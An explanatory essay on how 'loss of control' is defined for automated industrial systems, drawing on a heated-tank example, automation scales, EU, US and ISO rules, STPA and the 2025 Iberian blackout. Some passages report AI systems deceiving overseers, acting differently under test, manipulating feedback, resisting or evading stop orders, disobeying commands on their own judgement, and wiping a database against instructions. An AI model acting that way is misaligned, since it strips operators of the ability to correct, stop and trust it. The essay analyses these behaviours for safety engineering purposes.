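# What Counts as Loss of Control in Automated Industrial and Safety-Critical Systems

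## Controllers, plants and the people who supervise them

In industry and transport, loss of control is a failure to steer a physical process such as a chemical reactor, a power grid or an aircraft. Engineers, regulators and AI researchers all use the phrase, but they disagree about which failures it covers. The disagreement matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people, destroy equipment or severely damage the environment. Every such system has a *controlled process*, the physical process to be steered, and a *controller*, which steers it. The controller may be a person, a conventional program with fixed rules, or a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules an engineer wrote.

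### Once round a feedback loop

In a hypothetical factory, a tank of liquid has to stay at 60 °C. Steam flowing through a coil in the tank heats the liquid, and a valve regulates the flow. A thermometer in the liquid, which is the sensor, sends its reading to the controller. The controller compares the reading with the *set point*, the 60 °C that the operators entered, and sends a signal to the valve, which is the actuator. The valve moves, the liquid warms or cools, the thermometer gives a new reading, and the loop starts again. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, includes the same parts and the *disturbance*, a change in the process that has an outside cause and results in a new sensor signal.

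A very simple controller could use this rule, where T is the measured temperature:

valve opening (%) = 40 + 5 × (60 − T)

At 60 °C the valve is 40% open, which supplies just enough heat to replace what the tank loses. If cold liquid flows in and the temperature drops to 58 °C, the valve opens to 50%. If the temperature rises to 63 °C, it closes to 25%, so the correction always opposes the error. This rule alone leaves a small error for as long as the cold inflow lasts, because the valve stays more than 40% open only while the tank is below 60 °C. Practical controllers usually remove that error by adding a term that accumulates it over time. A learned controller might replace the formula with a neural network that also takes in the inflow rate and the price of steam, but the loop around it would be the same.

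If the thermometer sticks at 50 °C, the rule keeps giving a valve opening of 90%, however hot the liquid gets. The liquid heats toward boiling even though the arithmetic is right and the valve moves as it should.

### The layers behind the loop

Plant designers expect failures like the stuck thermometer and add further layers of protection to back up the feedback loop. *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites with major accident hazards, distinguishes control within normal operating limits from control within safe operating limits. For the tank, the normal range, where the feedback loop works, might be 55 to 65 °C, and the *safe limits* might end at 90 °C.

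The next layer is an alarm, set at 70 °C for example, and an operator who responds to it. Alarms usually let people correct a deviation early, so that the stronger protection is needed less often. HSE does not normally count them as safety related, but it does if the plant depends on the operator to prevent an accident. The operator is then part of the safety system, and HSE calls for an alarm that is independent of normal control and a simple written response that the operator has been trained to follow. HSE also warns about alarm floods, in which a disturbance sets off more alarms than anyone can act on.

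At 80 °C a *trip* shuts off the steam. A trip is a *safety function*, an automatic action, independent of normal control, that brings the process to a *safe state*. Here the safe state is a tank with no heat going in. A trip should stay tripped until somebody resets it, unless the designers can justify otherwise. An interlock acts earlier. It blocks an action that could start the trouble, such as opening the steam valve on an empty tank, and releases by itself when the condition clears. The last protection is physical relief. If pressure builds up in the tank, it pushes open a spring-loaded valve and is released without any sensor, software or electricity.

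This protection depends on the layers failing separately. If the alarm and the trip read the same stuck thermometer as the controller, both receive 50 °C and neither acts, so one fault defeats all three layers. HSE therefore asks that protective systems be sufficiently independent of the control system. Its suggested measures are separate sensors, wiring, logic and actuators and, where two electronic systems guard against the same hazard, different technology, software or manufacturers. A shared power supply can also disable two systems at once, as can a shared maintenance procedure if one technician miscalibrates both thermometers in the same way.

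Some safe states are also harder to hold than others. Shutting off steam needs no further effort, but a reactor that makes its own heat may need emergency cooling for hours, which makes the pumps and their power supply part of the safety function. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, written for assessors, asks for evidence that the company has allocated its safety functions to appropriate layers. Engineers then give each layer a numerical credit for the risk it removes.

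None of this requires a particular kind of controller. A company could use a learned system to control the steam valve and keep the same alarm, trip and relief valve.

### Regulation and command

"Control" can mean two things here, and much of the disagreement about losing it comes from confusing them. *Regulation* means that the process stays at the controller's target, such as a tank temperature of 60 °C. *Command* means that people decide what the target is, by entering a set point, changing it or shutting the system down.

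Suppose the steam valve jams open. The operators can still enter a lower set point, and the controller accepts it, but the process no longer follows it and the tank keeps heating. Suppose instead that the valve works but the operators' consoles have frozen. The controller still regulates the tank perfectly, holding it at 60 °C through every disturbance, but the operators have lost command, so nobody can change the temperature if tomorrow's product needs 45 °C. In a worse case, an intruder raises the set point to 75 °C and locks the operators out, and the loop then regulates just as well towards the intruder's aim.

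The same two cases occur in aircraft. An airliner in a stall departs from its flight path even though the pilots have working controls and know where they want to go. A drone that has lost its radio link may follow a stored route home to within a metre, though no one on the ground can change its course.

Regulation and command are not completely separate. An emergency stop that works through the jammed steam valve fails along with it, so one broken part can disable both regulation and the most important piece of command. This is one reason to give the emergency shutdown its own actuator. Designers also restrict command on purpose. The trip at 80 °C cuts the steam regardless of what the operator on shift wants, and an interlock blocks commands from people and computers alike. People approved these actions months or years earlier, when they approved the design. *Assent* can therefore apply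 to a single action or, in advance, to a defined range of actions.

### Supervisors and levels of automation

Computers close the feedback loops in an automated plant, so operators seldom move valves by hand. Instead, they set targets, watch displays and step in when something looks wrong. Human-factors researchers call this *supervisory control*. Much of the early thinking came from undersea work, in which an operator on a ship controls a mechanical arm in murky water over a slow, noisy link. If a computer on the underwater vehicle closes the fast loops, the delay only slows the operator's commands and does not make the arm unstable. The operator then plans, gives commands, monitors and, when needed, makes an *intervention* by stopping, overriding or redirecting the machine. Taking over is a separate step, called a *control transfer*, and it can go wrong. The operator's hand control and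 the arm may well be in different positions at that moment, and something has to reconcile them before the arm moves.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Automated systems differ in how much the computer may do without human approval. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels, which became the standard scale. The table paraphrases the 2000 version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which is worded slightly differently from the original.

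| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or leaves it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | **Approval: without it the computer does not act** |
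| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | **Veto only** |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | May ask |
| 9 | Acts, and determines whether to inform the person | May never learn of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because the system no longer needs the supervisor's approval and acts unless the supervisor objects. If the supervisor has fallen asleep, a level 5 system waits, but a level 6 system goes ahead.

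A level further down the table can be the safer one, and does not by itself mean that control is being lost. The trip on the heated tank is at level 7: it acts first, and HSE asks that it then indicate what it has done. Few engineers would want it at level 5, where it would wait for approval while the tank heated up. Each level applies to a particular decision, so one plant will occupy several levels at once. The steam valve is roughly at level 8, since nobody approves each movement but an operator can call up the reading, while a program that proposes new set points to save fuel might be at level 5. The scale also does not record how long a veto lasts, so two seconds and two hours both count as level 6.

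Researchers have other complaints about the scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens themselves split automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, acting), so a system can be highly automated at one stage and barely at another. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to the single dimension, on which any gain for the machine has to be a loss for the person. He put automation and human control on separate axes and argued that designers should seek a high degree of both. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and they dispute that such scales are useful for designing highly automated systems at all. That is a fair warning against treating a number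 from the table as a design, but the table is still a convenient way to state what a system may do without a person's approval.

Industry has its own scales. Gamer and Isaksson, two researchers at the engineering company ABB, proposed one with six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. They called their paper an opinion piece and a work in progress. Level 0 has no autonomy, though it may include a lot of low-level automation, and the heated tank with its feedback loop would be at this level. Level 1 is assistance, such as radar and laser sensing that helps a ship's crew see their surroundings better. At level 2 the machine takes over for a limited period when asked, like a ship's autopilot on a pre-defined route, with the captain still fully responsible. At level 3 the machine takes control in certain situations, and people confirm its proposals or act as the fallback. The example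 is drilling and then charging explosives in an underground mine. A level 4 system has full control in certain situations and learns from its past actions, as when a ship docks itself and the captain at most supervises. Level 5 covers all situations, possibly with nobody present, and Gamer and Isaksson called it aspirational.

Gamer and Isaksson draw their main line between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2 a person remains in active control, and from level 3 the person is "in a passive role at most". This line differs from the one Sheridan and Verplank draw between approval and veto. A mine operator who has to confirm each proposal counts as passive on the ABB scale, but has the full power of approval that defines level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's. Two engineers could therefore agree on every fact about the mine and still disagree about whether a person is in control of it.

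### How far the term varies

The meaning of "loss of control" varies even more across sectors. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a definition that policymakers could apply to AI and checked whether older safety-critical sectors had a suitable one. They found a collection of unrelated uses, often several within one sector.

Some uses of "loss of control" concern the regulation of a physical process. In the car industry, the term can mean a yaw motion (rotation about the vehicle's vertical axis) that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended path. In aviation it can mean departure from the intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry a chain reaction that ends in an explosion, as at Chernobyl. Other uses concern command, as when a remote pilot cannot command an unmanned aircraft or an adversary gains control of a weapon.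 Many uses concern neither. Nuclear regulators also apply the term to licensed radioactive material that has gone missing, cybersecurity agencies to unauthorised access to personal data, and a drug regulator to infections that spread unchecked. These uses share the idea of custody, that somebody was supposed to keep hold of something and did not. They have little bearing on an automated plant because they don't involve a controller steering a process; nothing was steering the missing radioactive material, for example.

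AI definitions diverge as well. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models speaks of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues test the two on a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The code's wording covers the incident. The report's wording does not, because people regained control easily. A US Senate bill of 2025 casts the net wider than either, and would count a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. (Apollo's own proposal is to grade events by how severe they are and how hard to stop.)

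Stix and colleagues concluded that the older sectors offer AI policy only limited help, since none of them has had to reckon with a system that itself drives the loss of control. For a plant with a learned controller the older meanings seem more useful than that, because the tank boils at the same temperature whatever is working the valve. Applied to such plants, the various uses yield four views of when control is lost:

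- Control is lost when the controlled process leaves its safe limits, whoever or whatever is steering it.
- Control is lost when no authorised person or controller can stop, override or redirect the system in time to prevent harm.
- Control is lost when a system operates without people who understand what it is doing and have given their assent to it, even if the process stays within its safe limits.
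- Control is lost only when the failure is hard or impossible to reverse, and lesser failures should go by another name.

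## The view that control is lost when the process leaves its safe limits

The basic argument for judging control by the process is that the process is what harms people. If the heated tank goes past 90 °C, the workers beside it are in the same danger whether the cause was a tired operator, a badly written formula or a neural network. On this view, all three cases count as the same loss of control, and a tank that stays within its limits is under control however odd its controller is.

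The view is also practical, because an inspector can read a temperature record without deciding what a neural network was optimizing for or whether the operator understood it. The limits stay the same when a company replaces a conventional controller with a learned one, so changing the software doesn't lower the standard. The view also covers failures in which every command is carried out, such as the stuck thermometer.

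### Chemical sites, oil wells and aircraft

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Under its definition, a fire, explosion or large release is a major accident if it results from "uncontrolled developments" while a site is operating, involves a dangerous substance, and seriously endangers health or the environment. The definition does not depend on who or what was controlling the process, or on whether anyone could have intervened.

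The same article also uses the phrase "loss of control of the processes" for a different purpose. When a company works out whether it holds enough of a substance to fall under the directive, it must include any substance that such a loss could foreseeably generate. A site can therefore be covered because of a chemical that would exist only if a reaction ran away.

The article defines neither phrase, so an inspector cannot use it to determine the temperature at which a development becomes "uncontrolled". IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022), a guide from a European environmental policy institute, describes the similar definition of a major accident in the previous directive as "not precise".

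US offshore rules are more concrete. The current eCFR text of section 250.188 requires a company to report every loss of well control to the regulator immediately and follow up in writing within 15 days. The term covers uncontrolled flow of fluids into an exposed rock formation or at the surface, including flow caused by a failure of surface equipment or procedures. It also covers any flow through a diverter, which is pipework that carries escaping fluid away from the rig, even when the diverter works as intended. The definition therefore includes both the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 and a much smaller flow that the crew vents without hurting anyone.

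Regulators can count events like these. *Loss of Well Control* (2012), the US regulator's tally, lists them by year and region from 2006. It warns that the 2006 figure may not be comparable with later ones, because the reporting rules changed that July.

CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) is a taxonomy for sorting aviation accidents and incidents for safety analysis. Its category for loss of control in flight includes deviation from the intended flight path, and the 2017 revision added wording on unmanned rotorcraft, so the category can apply without a pilot on board. The category does not quite fit this view, because an intended flight path depends on what somebody wants as well as on what the airframe can withstand.

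*Loss of Control In-flight*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, limits the term to accidents in which the flight crew could not maintain control and the deviation was unrecoverable. This is narrower than the CAST/ICAO category, which would also include an airliner that stalls, drops 2,000 metres and recovers. The stall that destroyed Air France 447 in 2009 meets both definitions.

### STAMP: safety as a control problem

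The engineer Nancy Leveson has turned this view into a general theory of accidents, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats every accident as a case of inadequate control. The theory starts from *safety constraints*, such as "the liquid must stay below 90 °C". As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, a controller acts to keep a system within these constraints, and a system ends up outside them because control has been lost.

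Traditional hazard analysis works best when an engineer can trace a hazard to a broken part. Leveson's STAMP model also covers accidents in which every part works. Suppose one program closes a tank's vent to save heat while another opens the steam valve to warm a cold batch. Each program does what its designers specified, but together they overpressure the tank. Leveson therefore treats safety as an *emergent* property of the whole system, which engineers can't find by testing the parts separately.

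Each controller in STAMP has a *process model*, a representation of what the process is doing and how it will respond. An operator's process model comes from training and experience. The process model in the tank's simple formula is little more than the latest temperature reading, and it is wrong when the thermometer sticks at 50 °C.

Controllers can also have controllers above them. The operator constrains the program, managers constrain the operator, and a regulator constrains the managers. A missing maintenance rule can therefore be as much a failure of control as a jammed valve.

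Engineers apply STAMP to a particular plant through a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the tank, a scalded worker is a loss and liquid above 90 °C is a hazard.
2. Draw the control structure, with every controller, the commands it can give and the feedback it gets.
3. Go through the commands and find the circumstances in which each would be unsafe.
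4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur, and set constraints on the design to prevent it.

*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in a particular worst-case environment. Under this definition, a tank with a blocked relief valve can be a hazard even when nothing else goes wrong.

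In the third step, engineers look for four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command "shut off the steam", they might find these:

- **The controller does not give it.** The liquid passes 80 °C, but the trip reads the stuck thermometer and does nothing.
- **The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.** Some liquids set solid when they cool, and cutting the steam could block an outlet that the plant needs in an emergency.
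- **The timing or order is wrong.** The trip acts at 95 °C, after the liquid has passed its limit.
- **The duration is wrong.** The steam goes off for a minute and comes back on while the liquid is still at 85 °C.

The same questions apply to people and machines. Mascherona and colleagues asked them about the handover of control between an AI system and the operators of a nuclear plant. The unsafe actions they found include a machine requesting a takeover too late, an operator taking over without knowing the state of the reactor, and a machine not taking control from an incapacitated operator. In every case the test is whether the plant loses control over its radiological hazards.

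A real example is a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US plant. The operators did not properly complete a transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual, and power rose to an excessive level within about 40 seconds. They lost control of the process during a transfer that was supposed to give them more direct command of the reactor.

### Systems that contain AI

Barrett and colleagues adapted STPA to systems that contain AI. They considered a human controller supervising a process that includes an AI system, and asked what could go wrong at each point in the control loop.

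Some causes lie in how people make decisions. They may have no safety constraints to apply, or outdated ones. They may relax a good constraint after a period without accidents that was due to luck. They may see that they should switch the AI off but not do it because the organisation has come to depend on it. They may also act too slowly.

Other causes are errors in the people's process model. They may overestimate the AI and give it work it can't do, or underestimate it and rely on safeguards that are too weak. They may believe it pursues the goal they trained it for when training produced a different one. It might also behave well only when it detects that it is being tested, or generalise badly once conditions drift from its training data.

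The remaining causes lie in the AI itself and its connections. An AI with other goals might comply only with commands that don't interfere with them, or manipulate the feedback people receive. It might also interfere with authentication, so that a legitimate command appears to come from an impostor. The list also includes ordinary network delays and transmission errors.

This set of prompts is useful, but there is little evidence to support it yet. Barrett and colleagues tried it on one invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to apply. They did not compare it with other methods and do not claim that it finds every path to loss of control.

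They also left out automated AI controllers, AI assistance for human controllers, interactions between several AI agents, malicious people, and everything before the operating phase. This is a large gap for an automated plant, since a learned system that operates a steam valve is an automated AI controller. An engineer could close part of this gap by treating the tank, the valve and the learned controller together as the process that a human supervises. The prompts about supervisors would then apply, but none would cover the fast loop between the learned controller and the valve.

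In one of Barrett and colleagues' loss scenarios, an AI system does not comply with a command because it works out that the command would push the process past a safety constraint. On the process view, control only means keeping the process within its constraints, so the AI has kept control, and the person who gave the command was about to lose it. The case belongs among the loss scenarios only if disobedience matters for some separate reason.

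### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal, in which more than 50 million people lost power, did not require any disobedience. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the briefing that accompanied the panel's findings, the blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

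Voltage on a grid depends heavily on *reactive power*, the part of the power in an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it, as can *shunt reactors* (large coils that operators connect to the grid), and this lowers the voltage. Generators disconnect to prevent damage when the voltage gets too high. If a generator was absorbing reactive power when it disconnected, the voltage rises further and the next generator may disconnect too.

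The table follows the panel's briefing and the fuller account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power oscillates across the grid. Operators damp the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltages climb. Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
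| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects and the system collapses |

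From the Granada trip to the collapse took 27 seconds.

The operators kept command of the transmission grid until very near the end, and their measures against the oscillations had worked. But they switched the shunt reactors by hand, and they had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and they did not have time to connect the rest.

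Much of the automatic equipment also did what people had set it up to do. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, as Spanish rules then required, so they absorbed less just when the grid needed them to absorb more. The emergency scheme that disconnects customers worked as designed, but its designers intended it for a shortage of generation and a falling frequency.

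Several conventional generators broke the rules by giving less voltage support than required, and some plants disconnected at voltages where the rules required them to stay connected. These problems came from settings and enforcement, and the panel reported no case of equipment resisting its operators' commands. Grid operators could not see or control most rooftop solar systems in the first place, so they could not have lost control of them.

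The parties disagree about blame. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintained that its reactors and capacitors had worked correctly and could not replace the dynamic voltage control that certain generators had failed to provide. The panel named many interacting causes, including the manual switching, and declined to assign liability. In a presentation at Cambridge, Bialek (2026) pointed out that only ten conventional plants were providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south, and that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. None of this affects whether the blackout counts as a loss of control on the process view. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's description of the key phenomenon, "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system".

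### Late limits, luck and near misses

The process view is easy to apply to the blackout because voltage is measurable, but the voltage crossed its limits very late. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV on occasion, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports 435.4 kV at the time of one of the trips at 12:33:16, eight seconds before the collapse. The panel cautioned that the lost generation might already have affected that reading. At that substation, the grid reached its limit at about the moment the cascade began to accelerate.

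Europe's official incident scale also recorded no overvoltage violation in Spain or Portugal during the blackout of 28 April 2025, although this was Europe's first overvoltage blackout. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), on the legal blog gruizlegal, reprints the part of the final report that classifies the incident. The voltage in Spain stayed above 1.1 times its reference value for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations did not count as violations either.

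The panel wants Spain to keep to the 420 kV maximum used elsewhere in Europe. A tighter limit would help, but it might not help much in a case this fast. Voltages had settled below 420 kV by 12:32, so an alarm at that level during the final rise would have given the operators less than a minute and a half to respond.

The same problem exists in slower processes. Suppose the tank's steam valve jams open at 61 °C, every other way of cutting off the steam also fails, and the liquid warms by one degree a minute. The tank stays within its 90 °C limit for the next 29 minutes, so by the bare definition it is under control during that time, even though nobody can cool it.

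A more serious difficulty is that a process can stay within its safe limits by luck. Suppose the controller, the alarm and the trip all read one thermometer, and it sticks at 60 °C. The formula holds the valve at 40%, which happens to be right as long as the inflow stays steady. The tank could run safely for weeks with no working automatic protection. Something similar was presumably true of the Spanish grid before 28 April. It already had a thin voltage margin and manually operated reactors, and the power stayed on because voltage had not yet risen as fast as it did that day.

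Defenders of the process view can answer that margins and near misses are measurable too, and some regulators already count them. On the US Arctic shelf, companies must immediately report any unexpected "kick", an inflow of fluid into the well, that could lead to a loss of well control. The IADC Lexicon's *Loss of Well Control*, an entry in a drilling contractors' glossary, quotes Norwegian guidance that goes further, defining the term as the failure of one or more well barriers, which can happen before anything escapes.

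Leveson's definition of a hazard also accounts for luck by assuming a worst-case environment, so the tank with the stuck thermometer is in a hazardous state whatever the inflow. Barrett and colleagues add, following Leveson, that control systems often degrade long before an accident, as organisations grow complacent or operators' process models go out of date. Regular audits can reveal these weaknesses while the process is still within its limits.

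The expert panel similarly recommends indicators that detect a weakened grid before an incident, a real-time display of the reactive power in reserve, and a routine check after every unexpected generator trip. Its simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so operators could have measured at least one of the important margins in advance.

I think this answer mostly works, but it changes the view.

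A Norwegian well with a failed barrier may not have leaked, so calling it out of control is a judgement about its protection and about whether anything would bring the process back if it began to leave its safe limits.

This view also depends on someone choosing which margins to measure. Red Eléctrica reported that the grid's inertia on the day, the resistance of its spinning generators to changes in frequency, was above the level that ENTSO-E recommends. The panel found that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The grid had a comfortable margin against a different failure from the one that occurred. Better measurements were possible, though, because a 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe had very similar root causes, and the recommendations that followed it already covered voltage support.

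## The view that control is lost when nobody can intervene in time

When the tank's steam valve jammed open at 61 °C, the liquid had 29 minutes left within its safe limits and nobody could cool it. People who judge control by the ability to intervene would say that the operators lost control when the valve jammed. On their view, a system is under control only if an authorised person or another authorised controller can stop, override or redirect it before it does harm. They don't consider a safe temperature at the time, or a long record of safe operation, to be enough.

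The argument is clearest for a learned controller. Suppose a neural network has run the steam valve for a year without a mistake. That is good evidence that it will handle conditions like last year's, but much weaker evidence that it will handle a new supplier's liquid or a sensor fault that never appeared in the training data. Nobody can list in advance everything such a controller might get wrong, but an engineer who can cut off the steam doesn't need the list, because the same action works whatever the mistake was.

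*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Eurasia Review about defence systems, takes a demanding version of the view. It argues that accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope, within the time the operation allows. In its example, the operator of an imaginary military logistics system finds that some data are unreliable and suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the suspension, but a software agent that had taken over part of the work keeps issuing changes through another service until it is too late to cancel them. On this view, control failed because the order to stop did not change what the system did, and nobody has to show that the software meant to disobey.

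The deadline makes this more than a demand for a stop button. Somebody has to notice the problem, decide what to do and get a command to the machinery, and then the process has to respond:

time to notice + time to decide + time to deliver the command + time for the process to respond < time left before harm

(Engineers call the time on the right, counted from the fault, the *process safety time*.) Suppose the tank has a hand valve further up the steam pipe and harm occurs at 90 °C. The operator needs 4 minutes to notice the rise, 3 to work out the cause and 5 to reach the hand valve and close it, and the hot coil goes on warming the liquid for another 2. That makes 14 minutes, well inside the 29, so the tank is under control. If the liquid warmed by five degrees a minute instead of one, it would pass 90 °C in just under six minutes, while the operator was still working out the cause, and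 the tank would not be under control even with the same valve and operator.

On the intervention view, the operators also lost control earlier in the Iberian blackout than they did on the process view, which dates the loss to when the voltage crossed its limit. By then, nobody could have connected enough shunt reactors by hand.

### The two conditions in ISO/IEC TS 8200

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked out the view in more detail. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification with the number TS 8200, is mainly guidance for people who design and use AI systems. It defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in the functioning of an AI system, and sets two conditions for it:

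1. The system can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
2. The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

A tank program could meet the second condition and fail the first. If it obeys every command but displays 50 °C because the thermometer is stuck, the operator can use the stop button but sees no reason to.

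Here, "controller" means whoever or whatever can step in from outside, which is narrower than its usual meaning in control engineering. The learned program that moves the steam valve is therefore the AI system, not the controller. The table applies the main terms to the tank.

| Term in TS 8200 | Meaning | Example on the heated tank |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where a controller can act | The set-point entry or the stop switch |
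| Engagement of control | A controller takes over a set of control points | The night operator logs in and the panel confirms it |
| Disengagement of control | A controller releases a set of control points | The day operator logs out |
| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | Steady running at 60 °C, or the steam shut off |
| Unsafe state | Any other state, including an uncertain one | The thermometer is stuck and nobody knows the temperature |
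| Out of control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for feasible instructions or cannot carry them out | The liquid is heating and the program ignores the stop command |

A control transfer consists of engagement and disengagement. It only changes who holds the control points, so a night operator who has just logged in has not yet done anything to the tank. If the day operator logs out before the night operator logs in, there may be an interval when nobody holds the control points. The incomplete transfer at Arkansas Nuclear One caused a similar problem. ISO/IEC advises designing transfers to reduce uncertainty on both sides and, ideally, completing them within a reasonable time.

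Neither condition includes a deadline, however. A program that accepts a stop command but carries it out ten minutes after the tank has boiled over would satisfy both as worded. What counts as "in time" depends on the hazards of the particular plant.

The definition of a safe state has another problem. It depends on the phrase "loss of control", which the specification's own list of terms does not define. The nearest defined term is "out of control state", but using it to fill the gap produces a circle:

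- An out of control state is a kind of unsafe state.
- An unsafe state is one that is not safe.
- A safe state is one without loss of control.

An engineer could avoid the circularity by defining loss of control as the system's inability to receive or carry out a feasible instruction. Every brief network outage would then count as a loss of control, and also as an unsafe state, even if the process were running perfectly.

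The specification describes a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", so the controller need not be a person. The wording doesn't make clear whether the other agent must also be authorised. On this account, a controllable AI system consists of two systems: one does the AI work, and the other makes it controllable and counts as the external agent. A plant could therefore run all night with a learned controller on the steam valve, an independent trip as the external agent and nobody on site, and still meet both conditions. ISO/IEC describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so meeting the conditions makes oversight possible but doesn't show that anyone is doing it.

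### The European code and the US drone rule

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does require people, since it defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The "or" could mean that losing any one of these abilities is enough, or that all three must be lost. Plant operators who can switch a model off but can no longer change its targets have lost control on the first reading but not on the second. The definition also gives no figure for how often a shutdown has to work to count as reliable.

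The two documents also list different causes. The European list includes deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes of goal, all of which concern the model's own behaviour. ISO/IEC's list for the out of control state includes communication interruption and limited resources, so a cut cable is enough to cause it. Neither list is presented as complete, but an engineer who worked only from the European one might not check for these causes.

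The code's reach into industry is limited. Its glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which excludes a small network trained only to work a steam valve. A general-purpose model that sends set points to a power station is much closer to the code's subject matter, because the code lists access to critical infrastructure as a possible source of risk. The commitments apply to the companies that develop the models, which can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's duties on stopping and overriding high-risk systems are separate from the code.

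US drone law requires a named individual to be able to intervene. Under section 107.19 of the federal aviation rules, in eCFR's *Remote pilot in command* (2016), the remote pilot of a small drone must be able to direct it so that the flight complies with the rules. Separately, the pilot must ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, property or other aircraft if there is a loss of control "for any reason". The section does not define loss of control, but its wording implies that one can happen without hurting anybody.

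FAA's *AC 107-2A* (2021), guidance from the US aviation regulator, allows the pilot to direct an automated drone with commands such as climb, descend, land now or fly to a new waypoint. The pilot remains in command while the autopilot works the controls. This applies to drones that the pilot can see. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that Part 108, the rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

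### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose a drone is inspecting a power line 400 metres from its pilot when the radio link fails. Before take-off, the pilot programmed it to respond to a lost link by waiting 5 seconds, climbing to 60 metres, flying straight back at 10 metres a second and landing. The climb takes 10 seconds, the level flight 40 and the descent 15, so with the wait the whole sequence takes 70 seconds. The pilot can watch the drone throughout but can't change anything it does.

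On the process view nothing has gone wrong, because the drone is where it should be, but on the intervention view the pilot has lost control for 70 seconds unless someone or something else can step in. The ISO/IEC wording gives no clear answer. It lists communication interruption as the first cause of an out of control state, but such a state also has to be unsafe. With an empty sky and a clear landing spot there are no unwanted consequences, so the state is unsafe only if the outage itself is a "loss of control", a phrase the wording leaves undefined.

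The FAA's guidance has a similar difficulty. It describes how an automated drone without a link continues its programmed flight or returns home. The next sentence requires the pilot to be able to change the route or altitude, or order an immediate landing, during automated flight, which the pilot cannot do while the link is down. The sensible reading is that the first sentence describes the backup for a lost link, and the second sets a requirement for how people equip and conduct the flight.

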